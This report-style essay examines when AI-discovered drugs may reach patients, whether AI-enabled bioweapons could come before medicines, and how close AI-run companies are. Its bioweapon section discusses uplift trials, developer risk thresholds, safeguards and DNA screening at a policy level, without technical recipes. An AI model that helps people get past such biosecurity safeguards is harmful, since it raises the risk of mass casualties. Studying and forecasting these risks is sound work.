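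AI helped find the target and design the molecule. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), the company's PandaOmics software combined molecular data from scarred tissue with scientific papers and patents, and ranked an enzyme called TNIK first among targets of its type. A second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules that might block the enzyme. The discovery paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024), reports that the team took roughly 18 months from finding the target to choosing a molecule for further development. Insilico's researchers put the industry average at two and a half to four years, so AI may have saved one to two and a half years.

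Zuojun Xu, the professor who leads the Phase III trial, says that nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis. If he is right, the software found an idea that people had missed, which is more valuable than finding a known one faster. But the software was a specialised tool, and people still had to make the molecules and plan the experiments, so rentosertib is not a product of research-capable AI.

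The molecule reduced scarring in animals, and a Phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers then completed what this report calls the demonstration stage. Insilico went on to a Phase IIa trial, an early test in patients, with 71 people at 22 sites in China. Doctors randomly assigned them to a placebo or to the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and patients could continue their usual medicines.

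The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about equally common in all four groups. Patients who stopped treatment because of side effects usually did so because of liver toxicity or diarrhoea, according to Drug Discovery and Development. Doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a full breath. On average, it rose by 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in patients on placebo.

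The difference of 118.7 mL is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients. If individual changes over 12 weeks had a standard deviation of 180 mL (an invented figure), the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about zero to nearly 240 mL, so the true benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice the reported one.

Singling out the most impressive of three doses also tends to overstate its effect, because luck probably helped it stand out. Insilico describes the benefit as rising with the dose, yet patients on 30 mg twice a day took the same daily total as those on 60 mg once a day. And 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that progresses over years. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* (2026) reports that researchers plan a separate Phase IIa trial with 60 patients in the United States, which would show whether the result holds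 outside China.

Like rentosertib's developers, the developers of taladegib, another experimental drug for the disease, reported early gains in lung capacity from a Phase IIa trial (HCPLive, 2025). Rentosertib's discoverers write that earlier targets for the disease did not lead to effective treatments.

The Phase III trial should give a much clearer answer. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug. The company plans to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks with either rentosertib or a placebo. The main outcome is how fast the patients' lung capacity declines over the year. With 160 patients in each group and the same invented standard deviation, the margin of error would shrink from about 120 mL to about 40 mL.

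Xu expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III "under favorable conditions", or between autumn 2029 and autumn 2030. But the official trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Chinese regulators will need time to review them, so the first approval is more likely in 2030 than in 2029. Each patient is treated for a year, but the results are due 37 months after the first dose. Most of the remaining time is probably spent finding patients, since they join gradually and the last one to enrol also needs a full year of treatment. Faster recruitment could therefore bring the results forward by many months without changing the drug or the treatment period.

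### Zasocitinib and the meaning of "AI-discovered"

Another drug could reach patients sooner. Zasocitinib is a daily pill for plaque psoriasis, an immune disease that causes scaly patches on the skin. Takeda, the Japanese company that owns it, announced in September 2026 that the FDA had accepted its application for priority review. A decision is due in the first quarter of 2027. The European regulator is also reviewing the drug.

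The evidence for zasocitinib is much stronger than for rentosertib. In two Phase III trials with a total of 1,801 participants, about 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% and 13% of those on placebo. Takeda's *Zasocitinib Delivered Superior Efficacy Versus Deucravacitinib in New Phase 3 Head-to-Head Results* (2026) reports that in a further trial, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% of those on a rival pill, deucravacitinib. These figures come from Takeda, but the trials were large and the differences are far too big to be due to chance.

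Zasocitinib is less clearly an AI drug. BioSpace uses the label in its headline *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* (2026). Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, combined physics-based simulations with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Dermatology Times supports the label, reporting that these methods let the designers predict how well a compound would fit the target instead of relying on trial and error. But Peter Tummino, Nimbus's head of research, rejects the phrase "first AI-approved drug" for a compound that the company identified in 2020.

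AI did not find zasocitinib's target either. Researchers already knew that blocking the enzyme TYK2 could treat psoriasis, and in 2022 the FDA approved deucravacitinib, which also blocks TYK2, as BioPharma Dive reports. Zasocitinib is therefore a borderline case. If it qualifies, the first AI-enabled drug could reach first use in early 2027. If AI must have found both the target and the molecule, the leading candidate is rentosertib and the date is around 2030.

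Zasocitinib also shows that little of the delay comes from design. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, and Takeda bought it in 2022, after a mid-stage trial. AJMC (2025) reported the main Phase III results three years later, in December 2025. Patients' skin had cleared within 16 weeks, so waiting for the disease to respond took up only a small part of those three years.

A third drug, an antibody called GB-0895, is in Phase III trials for severe asthma. Its developer, Generate Biomedicines, says it used AI to improve the antibody. AIAIAI.FYI lists two trials of 786 people each. The first patient received the drug in January 2026. The company expects to finish recruiting in the first half of 2028, and the main results are due in late 2028 or early 2029.

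### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

Some AI drugs have already failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a candidate for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the candidate did not get beyond an early trial, Bilodeau writes. Developers abandoned another AI candidate in Phase I, and a third failed in Phase IIa. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug.

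Bilodeau reports that few AI drugs have reached trials. Those that have been tested tend to do better than other drugs in Phase I, but the advantage may not last in later phases. A plausible reason is that Phase I mainly tests whether people tolerate the drug, which developers can partly predict from the molecule's chemistry. In Phase II, a drug can fail because its target matters less to the disease than researchers thought, and data about disease in living people are much scarcer than data about molecules.

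With so few drugs, even a real advantage would be hard to detect. If five out of ten AI drugs passed Phase II, they would beat the usual rate of one in three, but ten ordinary drugs would do at least as well about one time in five by luck alone. Companies also use the "AI-discovered" label loosely, so the success rate depends on which drugs an analyst includes. The evidence so far supports the claim that AI speeds up the search for molecules, but not yet the claim that it makes drugs more likely to work.

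### Would better drugs make trials faster?

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei suggested that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. His earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* argues that much of the slowness of trials comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it does more good than harm. Regulators can decide much faster when a drug works very well. They approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks they could have done so in about two.

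Amodei's forecast therefore depends on AI producing drugs with much larger effects than today's. He expects this because he thinks roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Small groups of talented researchers make most of these discoveries, and he guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often.

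Teslo objects that a better drug is more likely to pass its trial but won't necessarily get through it faster, because hospitals still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the outcome. She compares the problem to London's housing shortage, which persists although builders have known for centuries how to build houses.

If each drug has a 10% chance of getting through trials, a developer needs to test 22 independent candidates to have a 90% chance of at least one success. At a 50% chance, four are enough. Better candidates would therefore save a great deal of money and require many fewer volunteers. But they would save time only if the developer would otherwise have tested one drug after another. If all the trials run at once, the first success would come no sooner with better candidates.

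Teslo's best evidence comes from osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it: rats whose ovaries have been removed, because their bones respond to drugs much as women's bones do after menopause. Partly for this reason, 83.7% of osteoporosis drugs in Phase III succeed. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development, because Phase III trials are so slow and expensive that companies stay away. Each trial has to wait for enough patients to break bones, which typically means following 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

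A reader argued on the website of Teslo's publisher, Asimov Press, that Teslo was thinking of today's software, which proposes molecules, while Amodei is writing about AI that matches or surpasses the best scientists. Such AI, the reader said, could invent faster ways of testing, like accurate simulations or organs grown from a patient's own cells. The reader added that if every patient in a trial were healthy after a few months, nobody would insist on 15 years of further studies.

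The statistics partly support this reply, even for osteoporosis. If 2% of untreated patients break a bone each year and a new drug prevents every fracture, a trial would need enough untreated patients to expect about eight fractures. That means 400 patients followed for one year, or 1,600 for three months, with an equally large group taking the drug. A drug that is half as effective would need about four times as many people, because the number of patients required rises with the inverse square of the effect.

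Safety is harder to establish quickly. If 400 people take a drug and none has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 130. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, about 3,000 people must take the drug without a serious reaction, however well it works. Some harms also take years to appear. Doctors might accept that uncertainty for a fatal lung disease but not for a mild skin condition. A very effective drug could therefore reach dying patients quickly, while healthier people waited for more evidence.

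The two sides disagree mainly about what AI will invent. Teslo is right that a better search for molecules won't speed up trials by itself, and none of the leading AI drugs works well enough to make a large trial unnecessary. Amodei's one-year figure is plausible for a drug with a very large, quick effect on a serious disease, but he can't yet name one. The COVID-19 vaccines are also a favourable example, because so many people were catching the virus that the trials could collect enough cases within months.

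### How could trials become shorter?

Teslo argues that AI also needs faster trials to design better drugs. Developers train most drug-discovery models on data from cells and animals, which predict human reactions poorly, and the missing data can come only from people. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* similarly doubts that biologists could make full use of a superintelligent AI today, because they have too few high-quality datasets. Even an AI that ran its own experiments, as Amodei envisages, couldn't learn from the first trials until their results came in.

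Her first proposal is to use more surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that predict how patients will fare. An osteoporosis trial could measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. Rentosertib's Phase III trial already does something similar by using lung capacity as its main outcome instead of survival. AI could help find new surrogates by comparing data from many past trials. But Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as an endpoint, in which scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process caused more delay than the science did.

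A drug can also improve a surrogate measurement without helping the patient. A commenter on Teslo's essay worried that companies would advertise benefits that nobody had checked. Another replied that some ineffective drugs would be acceptable if investors funded many more drugs overall. Regulators could reduce the risk by approving a drug based on the surrogate and requiring its maker to continue the trial, though patients would meanwhile take a drug of uncertain value.

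Teslo also wants other countries to copy Australia's rules for early trials. In Australia, an ethics committee approves most early trials and the developer only notifies the regulator, who can still inspect or stop a trial. In the United States, a developer usually needs to apply to both the FDA and an ethics board before Phase I. In informal interviews, industry leaders estimated that Australian sites start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast. The estimate covers only the start of the shortest phase, so copying the rules would probably shorten the whole process by months, not years.

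Today's AI can help with trial paperwork, choosing hospitals and finding suitable patients. Teslo expects only small gains without changes to the rules. Three years passed between Takeda's purchase of zasocitinib and the drug's trial results, which suggests that the gains could be larger in some cases if AI removed much of the delay in setting up trials and recruiting patients.

Faster trials would affect which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepted short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. The study also estimated that each year cut from the time to market would raise investment by 7 to 23%. If trials stay slow, companies may therefore apply AI's best ideas first to diseases in which results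 come quickly, while treatments for ageing wait for decades of evidence.

### Two timelines

How much this affects the order in which the technologies arrive depends on whether AI shortens trials or only discovery. The table follows a hypothetical drug whose developers begin work at the start of 2029, just after AI reaches parity. The drug succeeds at the first attempt, and the durations are round numbers, mostly within the ranges given earlier.

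| Stage | Today's pace | Instant discovery | Instant discovery and shorter trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | 3 years | 0 | 0 |
| Animal tests | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Phase I | ½ year | ½ year | ¼ year |
| Phase II | 2 years | 2 years | ½ year |
| Phase III | 3½ years | 3½ years | 1 year |
| Review | 1 year | 1 year | ½ year |
| Total | 11 years | 8 years | 3¼ years |
| Patients can get it | Start of 2040 | Start of 2037 | Spring 2032 |

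If AI makes discovery instantaneous and nothing else changes, patients get the drug three years sooner, only about 1.4 times as fast as today. A technology explosion that began in 2029 could then be most of the way through its decade before doctors prescribed any drug discovered during it. Shorter trials and a quicker review would save almost five more years. The drug would then arrive a little over three years after parity, early enough that it might arrive before technologies that need new factories.

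The shorter timeline would work for a disease like psoriasis, because doctors can see a large improvement within 16 weeks, which leaves time in a year to recruit patients. It would be too short for a drug against ageing, or any other treatment whose benefits take years to appear. Amodei's figure of about one year from start to finish would bring the invented drug forward to 2030, but only if laboratory models were good enough to replace most of the animal tests and the trial phases overlapped.

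Governments could also change the rules for early trials or pool data on surrogate endpoints before parity. If they do so in the late 2020s, the first drugs designed by research-capable AI will enter a faster system. If they wait until those drugs exist, years of negotiations like those over bone density could use up much of the time that AI saves.

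## Could AI-enabled bioweapons come before the medicines?

A drug that AI designed just after parity might take three to eight years to reach patients, mostly because of clinical trials and regulatory review. The makers of a biological weapon would skip both, so the same advances in biology could produce a weapon years before a cure, although a weapon has delays of its own.

The evidence on when AI could enable bioweapons is indirect. It consists of experiments with harmless tasks, AI developers' judgements about their own models, and experts' estimates of risk.

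### Known weapons and new ones

Forecasts about AI and bioweapons often merge two abilities. The first is helping people with little training to make an existing weapon, which would increase the number of people who could attempt an attack. The second is helping experts to develop a new weapon, which would increase the harm that a few well-equipped groups could do.

AI may help people make known biological weapons before it helps them make new ones. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which summarises a Guardian report from October 2026, says that experts worry more in the near term about organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff. Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, says AI would amplify these organisations' expertise, not replace it. Experts regard entirely new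 pathogens as a longer-term risk. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, a forecast posted on an online forum, gives a similar order, in which AI first helps experts with known weapons, then novices with known weapons, and only later anyone with new ones.

### Why a weapon could come first

Unlike a medicine, a weapon doesn't need a regulator's approval, proof that it is safe, or a company that expects to make money from it. Medicines go through years of trials and review to protect patients from harmful or useless drugs, and a weapon's makers don't care about protecting patients. They also wouldn't be put off by a lack of customers, which discourages drug companies from working on osteoporosis.

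The standard of success is also lower for a bioweapon. A drug has to help many of the people who take it and seriously harm very few, while an attacker might accept a crude and unreliable weapon.

A technology explosion would widen the gap. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing down everything that can't keep pace. If biological research ran ten times as fast while trials still took six years, biology would advance as much during one drug's trials as it would in 60 years at today's pace. A weapon's makers could use discoveries from those six years that came too late for the medicines doctors were prescribing.

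### What slows a weapon down

The main reply is that making a weapon takes more than knowledge. Brendan Walker-Munro, a security researcher at Southern Cross University in Australia, distinguishes having a recipe from being able to carry it out. Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, which relays his comments to the Australian broadcaster ABC, reports that experts think AI does not yet let ordinary people make biological weapons easily. Making one still requires laboratory skill, equipment and materials.

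Testing is another obstacle. Drug developers learn from every trial, including the failures, but attackers cannot run open trials, so they may have no reliable way of knowing whether a weapon would work as intended. A more intelligent AI would not solve this by itself, because the lack of human data that holds back drug design would also hold back the design of new weapons. A state could test more than a lone attacker could, but it would risk causing an accident or being discovered.

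Legal controls matter because attackers who ignore them still depend on people who follow them. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned states from developing such weapons since 1975. In July 2026 the White House issued a new policy on high-risk biological research. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the US National Institutes of Health, said it treats some categories of research as too risky to pursue and holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for reporting risks, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

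Finally, few people have both the motive and the means. Most people who work in well-equipped laboratories don't want to cause an epidemic, and a government would have to fear that the disease would spread to its own population. AI could give the means to more of the people who have the motive. Suppose 200 people in the world have some scientific training and want to cause mass death, but only 1% of them, or two people, could do the laboratory work. If AI raised the share to 11%, there would be 22.

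These obstacles hinder some attackers more than others. According to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), governments may be able to block a lone attacker by restricting information and materials, but must rely mostly on deterrence against a state programme.

The known cases are ambiguous. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers outside the United States had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. It banned their accounts, but Digi24 notes that legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. Indian police investigated an alleged plot whose suspects had consulted chatbots, but it is unclear whether the answers helped them. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that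 an AI agent has started a bioweapons project on its own.

### Can AI make up for inexperience?

Biologists disagree about how much the need for hands-on skill protects against bioweapons. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that their field may rely too heavily on this protection.

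Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest public experiment on the question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete harmless tasks that stood in for skills an attacker might need. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers had the developers' biological safety filters switched off.

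AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more finishers in the AI group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

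The AI group made more partial progress. It had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have helped modestly or not at all, but it is unlikely to have tripled the success rate. The researchers devised this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison planned in advance.

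Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, and the AI group became less confident in its models between the second and eighth weeks. People who used AI more heavily did no better on the one task with enough data to check.

The trial can't show how much later models would help. Its participants also had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More practised users might have got more out of the same models. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to combine the tasks into a complete project, so success in the trial would not show that a beginner could carry out such a project alone.

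A reanalysis suggests that bad advice from the models explains part of the disappointing result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports what SecureBio and the research organisation RAND found in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, only 29 of the 77 people with AI finished with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. Planning required no manual skill, and the models often got it wrong. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

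That weakens the trial as evidence that the need for hands-on skill will stop beginners, and a repeat with newer models could well find a larger effect. However, the people who arrived at a workable plan may also have been more capable, so others given good advice might not succeed as often. Even with perfect plans, more than half of the group might still have failed at the lab work.

### What have AI developers concluded?

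Developers must judge how dangerous a model is before releasing it, usually without a trial of this size. OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) explains that this refers to known threats. OpenAI first applied the rating in July 2025 to ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for users. The *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI's safety report on the product, states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition and chose the rating as a precaution. OpenAI repeated the rating and the caveat in its report on *GPT-5*. The trial's weak result does not contradict the rating, which means that OpenAI could not confidently rule out the danger.

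Anthropic has separate thresholds for AI models that can help with known chemical and biological weapons and for those that can help with new ones. *CB Threat Models* defines the first threshold, CB-1, as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic once described the second, CB-2, in terms of help for moderately resourced teams backed by experts. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that a model must now be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon.

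Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording appears harder to meet, because a model could speed up an expert team considerably without being able to replace its best member.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had passed CB-1 but not CB-2. According to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the company's safety report, Anthropic considered the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, the company treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, according to its *Transparency Hub*, and concluded that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2.

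Outsiders can check these conclusions only in part. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the judgement on new weapons depends on labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. The judgements also concern what a model can do, which differs from what the public can get it to do. Anthropic released the September model in two versions, and its *System Card* (2026) says the general-use version has extra safeguards against dangerous requests in biology.

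By these judgements, AI could help beginners with known weapons before regulators had fully approved any AI-discovered drug. But this compares early help with weapons to a late stage of drug development. AI helped with medicine first, since it had already helped chemists design rentosertib several years earlier.

The order is more worrying for new weapons. A model that could replace world-leading specialists from start to finish would be close to research-capable AI in one field, so AI would probably reach CB-2 around the time it could design new medicines without much human guidance. Those medicines would then need years of trials. A weapon would still need people willing and able to make it, but a well-equipped group with such people could finish before the medicines were ready.

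### How likely do experts think a disaster is?

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems in a written test.

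Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The test run by the institute and SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025.

But forecasters overestimated how much AI would help with practical work. For Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the institute asked 77 people to predict the result of the Active Site trial. The median forecast was that 27% of participants with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share. Virologists predicted 40%, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, predicted 16%. AI's scores on written tests had improved faster than experts expected, but the improvement had not carried over to the laboratory.

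Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the result. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of participants with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If a repeat instead found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, they would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%. The SecureBio and RAND findings cast doubt on their forecast that success rates will grow so slowly.

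We shouldn't simply treat 1.5% as the current risk, because the second group gave 0.3% after AI had passed the virology test that was supposed to raise the estimate to 1.5%. The groups contained different people, and the second also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, forecasters were evidently less worried about AI passing a written test once it had happened. Both surveys included laboratory accidents, so even the lower figures cover more than AI-enabled attacks.

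*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses a simple model to estimate the risk from lone attackers. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a dangerous pathogen and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report puts this at 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million per epidemic. The estimate is useful for judging the stakes, but there was no sign in the trial that mid-2025 models helped beginners anywhere near that much.

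Much higher figures usually refer to something broader. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 surveyed AI experts saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks within five years. That category covers every kind of weapon, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies.

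The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

### Which defences could be ready in time?

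Some defences need human trials, but others need only money, factories or laws. This difference largely determines which defences could be ready first, and that matters if a weapon could arrive before new medicines.

| Defence | Does it need human trials? | What else could delay it | When it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | No | Laws, technical standards and suppliers' cooperation | Before anyone makes a weapon |
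| Early detection | Not for monitoring the environment, though tests for patients must be checked on patients | Equipment, laboratories and data sharing | At the start of an outbreak |
| Protective equipment | No | Factories and stockpiles | As soon as people wear it |
| Vaccines | Yes | Identifying the pathogen, and manufacturing | Usually months or years later |

Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check who their customers are and whether an order contains a dangerous sequence. On 5 November 2026, the White House made such checks a condition of federal research funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science grants will have to buy from certified suppliers, and that NIST, a government standards agency, will test the screening systems. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five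 years. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

Politics is the main source of delay here. The White House issued the policy 15 months after its own deadline, and a later president could change it. The policy covers only buyers with federal funding, but Congress is considering bills that would extend screening to the whole market. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA manufacturers in calling for a law requiring screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

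Other countries would also have to take part, since DNA is sold internationally. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, aims by 2030 to have more than 80% of suppliers screening orders and customers, and 90% recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If AI reaches parity before 2030, screening would still be incomplete at that point, even on Sentinel Bio's schedule.

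AI could help detect outbreaks earlier by analysing samples. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* mentions a company, Radical Numerics, that says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens. Independent laboratories would need to confirm that claim before anyone could rely on it. The same page cites a warning from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense that investigators are not fully ready to establish who was responsible for an attack. That would make it harder to deter states that expect to remain anonymous.

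Protective equipment such as respirators and air filters doesn't have to be designed for a particular pathogen. Effective products already exist, so governments could stockpile them without waiting for AI or for trials. The limits are manufacturing capacity and willingness to pay for equipment that may sit unused for years.

Vaccines are a harder problem, because developers need to know what they are protecting against. They also couldn't repeat the quick COVID-19 trials before an outbreak. They could study a vaccine's safety and the immune response to it, but not whether it prevents infection with a disease that nobody has. They can still prepare by testing general-purpose vaccine technologies and building factories in advance. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, calls DNA screening only one of many tools and wants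 more resources for vaccines and hospitals.

Britain is trying to speed up both medicine and prevention, an example of what forecasters call differential development. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to support research on medicines and vaccines, while working to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Spending on monitoring and equipment could improve protection before parity, but a vaccine against an unknown pathogen can't enter trials until someone has identified the pathogen.

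## How close are companies run by AI?

Developing drugs and biological weapons requires laboratory work, which faster thinking shortens only a little, but many businesses need no laboratory. The work of a translation agency or an online shop is mostly messages, decisions and payments, all of which AI could take over once it is good enough. An automated company could therefore arrive years before the first medicine from research-capable AI, and perhaps before parity.

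### From single tasks to a whole firm

To run a firm, an AI has to be good at the firm's tasks, and it also has to decide which tasks need doing and judge the results. When a designer draws a logo, for example, someone else has decided that the firm needs one and will check the design before paying for it.

| Step | What AI takes over | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| A task | One piece of work, which a person requests and checks | – |
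| A department | A continuing job such as bookkeeping or customer service | Long-term memory, choosing what to do next, and checking its own work |
| A firm with no employees | Everything, including prices, suppliers and strategy | Handling money, dealing with outsiders, and legal responsibility |

Memory is a problem because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. To run a department for a year, it has to keep notes on what it has promised and to whom, and find the right note months later. Mistakes with money are harder to undo than mistakes in a report, because a manager may never recover a bad payment. Outsiders are harder to deal with than colleagues because some of them profit when the AI gets something wrong. Somebody also has to be responsible for the firm's taxes, contracts and accidents.

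Small error rates also add up. If a firm makes 200 important decisions a year and the AI gets 99% of them right, the chance of a year without a serious mistake is only 13%. Human managers make mistakes too, and most firms survive them, but only if somebody notices in time.

### Can AI finish a freelancer's project?

The most informative test of the first step is the Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, for which clients paid more than $140,000 in total. In one, the AI is given a recorded voiceover and must make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with that of the professional who did the original job. The automation rate is the share of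 projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

That rate has risen quickly. When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent managed 2.5%, or 6 of the 240 projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%, or 99 projects, and Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* quotes the same scores, but Scale's staff run the human evaluations, so the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's own testing.

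The Center for AI Safety says the score doubles every three months. At that pace it would reach 100% by March 2027, so the doubling has to stop by then. Part of the rise came from a better test set-up. For the July results, the researchers gave each model a second AI agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. The model then revised the work until the critic approved it or the money ran out.

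They capped that money at $150 per project for Fable 5. At that cap, a model that succeeds 15.8% of the time needs about six attempts for each success, which could cost up to $950. With a 41.3% success rate, the cost falls to about $360 at most. The average project in the index cost the client a little under $600, so by this rough measure, AI went from more expensive than a freelancer to cheaper, on average, in four months. However, the median project cost only $200, and a client would also have to pay someone to find out which attempts had succeeded.

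AI also has difficulty checking the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas the humans had passed 6.3%. GPT-5.5 had illustrated one bathroom design with an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. To catch this, a judge had to open the 3D model in the right program and look at it. An AI manager that can't do this would accept bad work from its AI staff. In a firm with no human employees, that would matter more than the quality of any single project.

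The index's results are also a reason not to use time horizons to predict when companies will be automated, since models did no worse on projects that took people longer. In July the models still couldn't transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

A high score still wouldn't mean that AI can do a freelancer's whole job. Brand and Burnham point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that such tests consist of well-defined and fairly self-contained tasks. The client has already decided what to buy and gathered the files. The index doesn't include conversations with clients or work that lasts for months.

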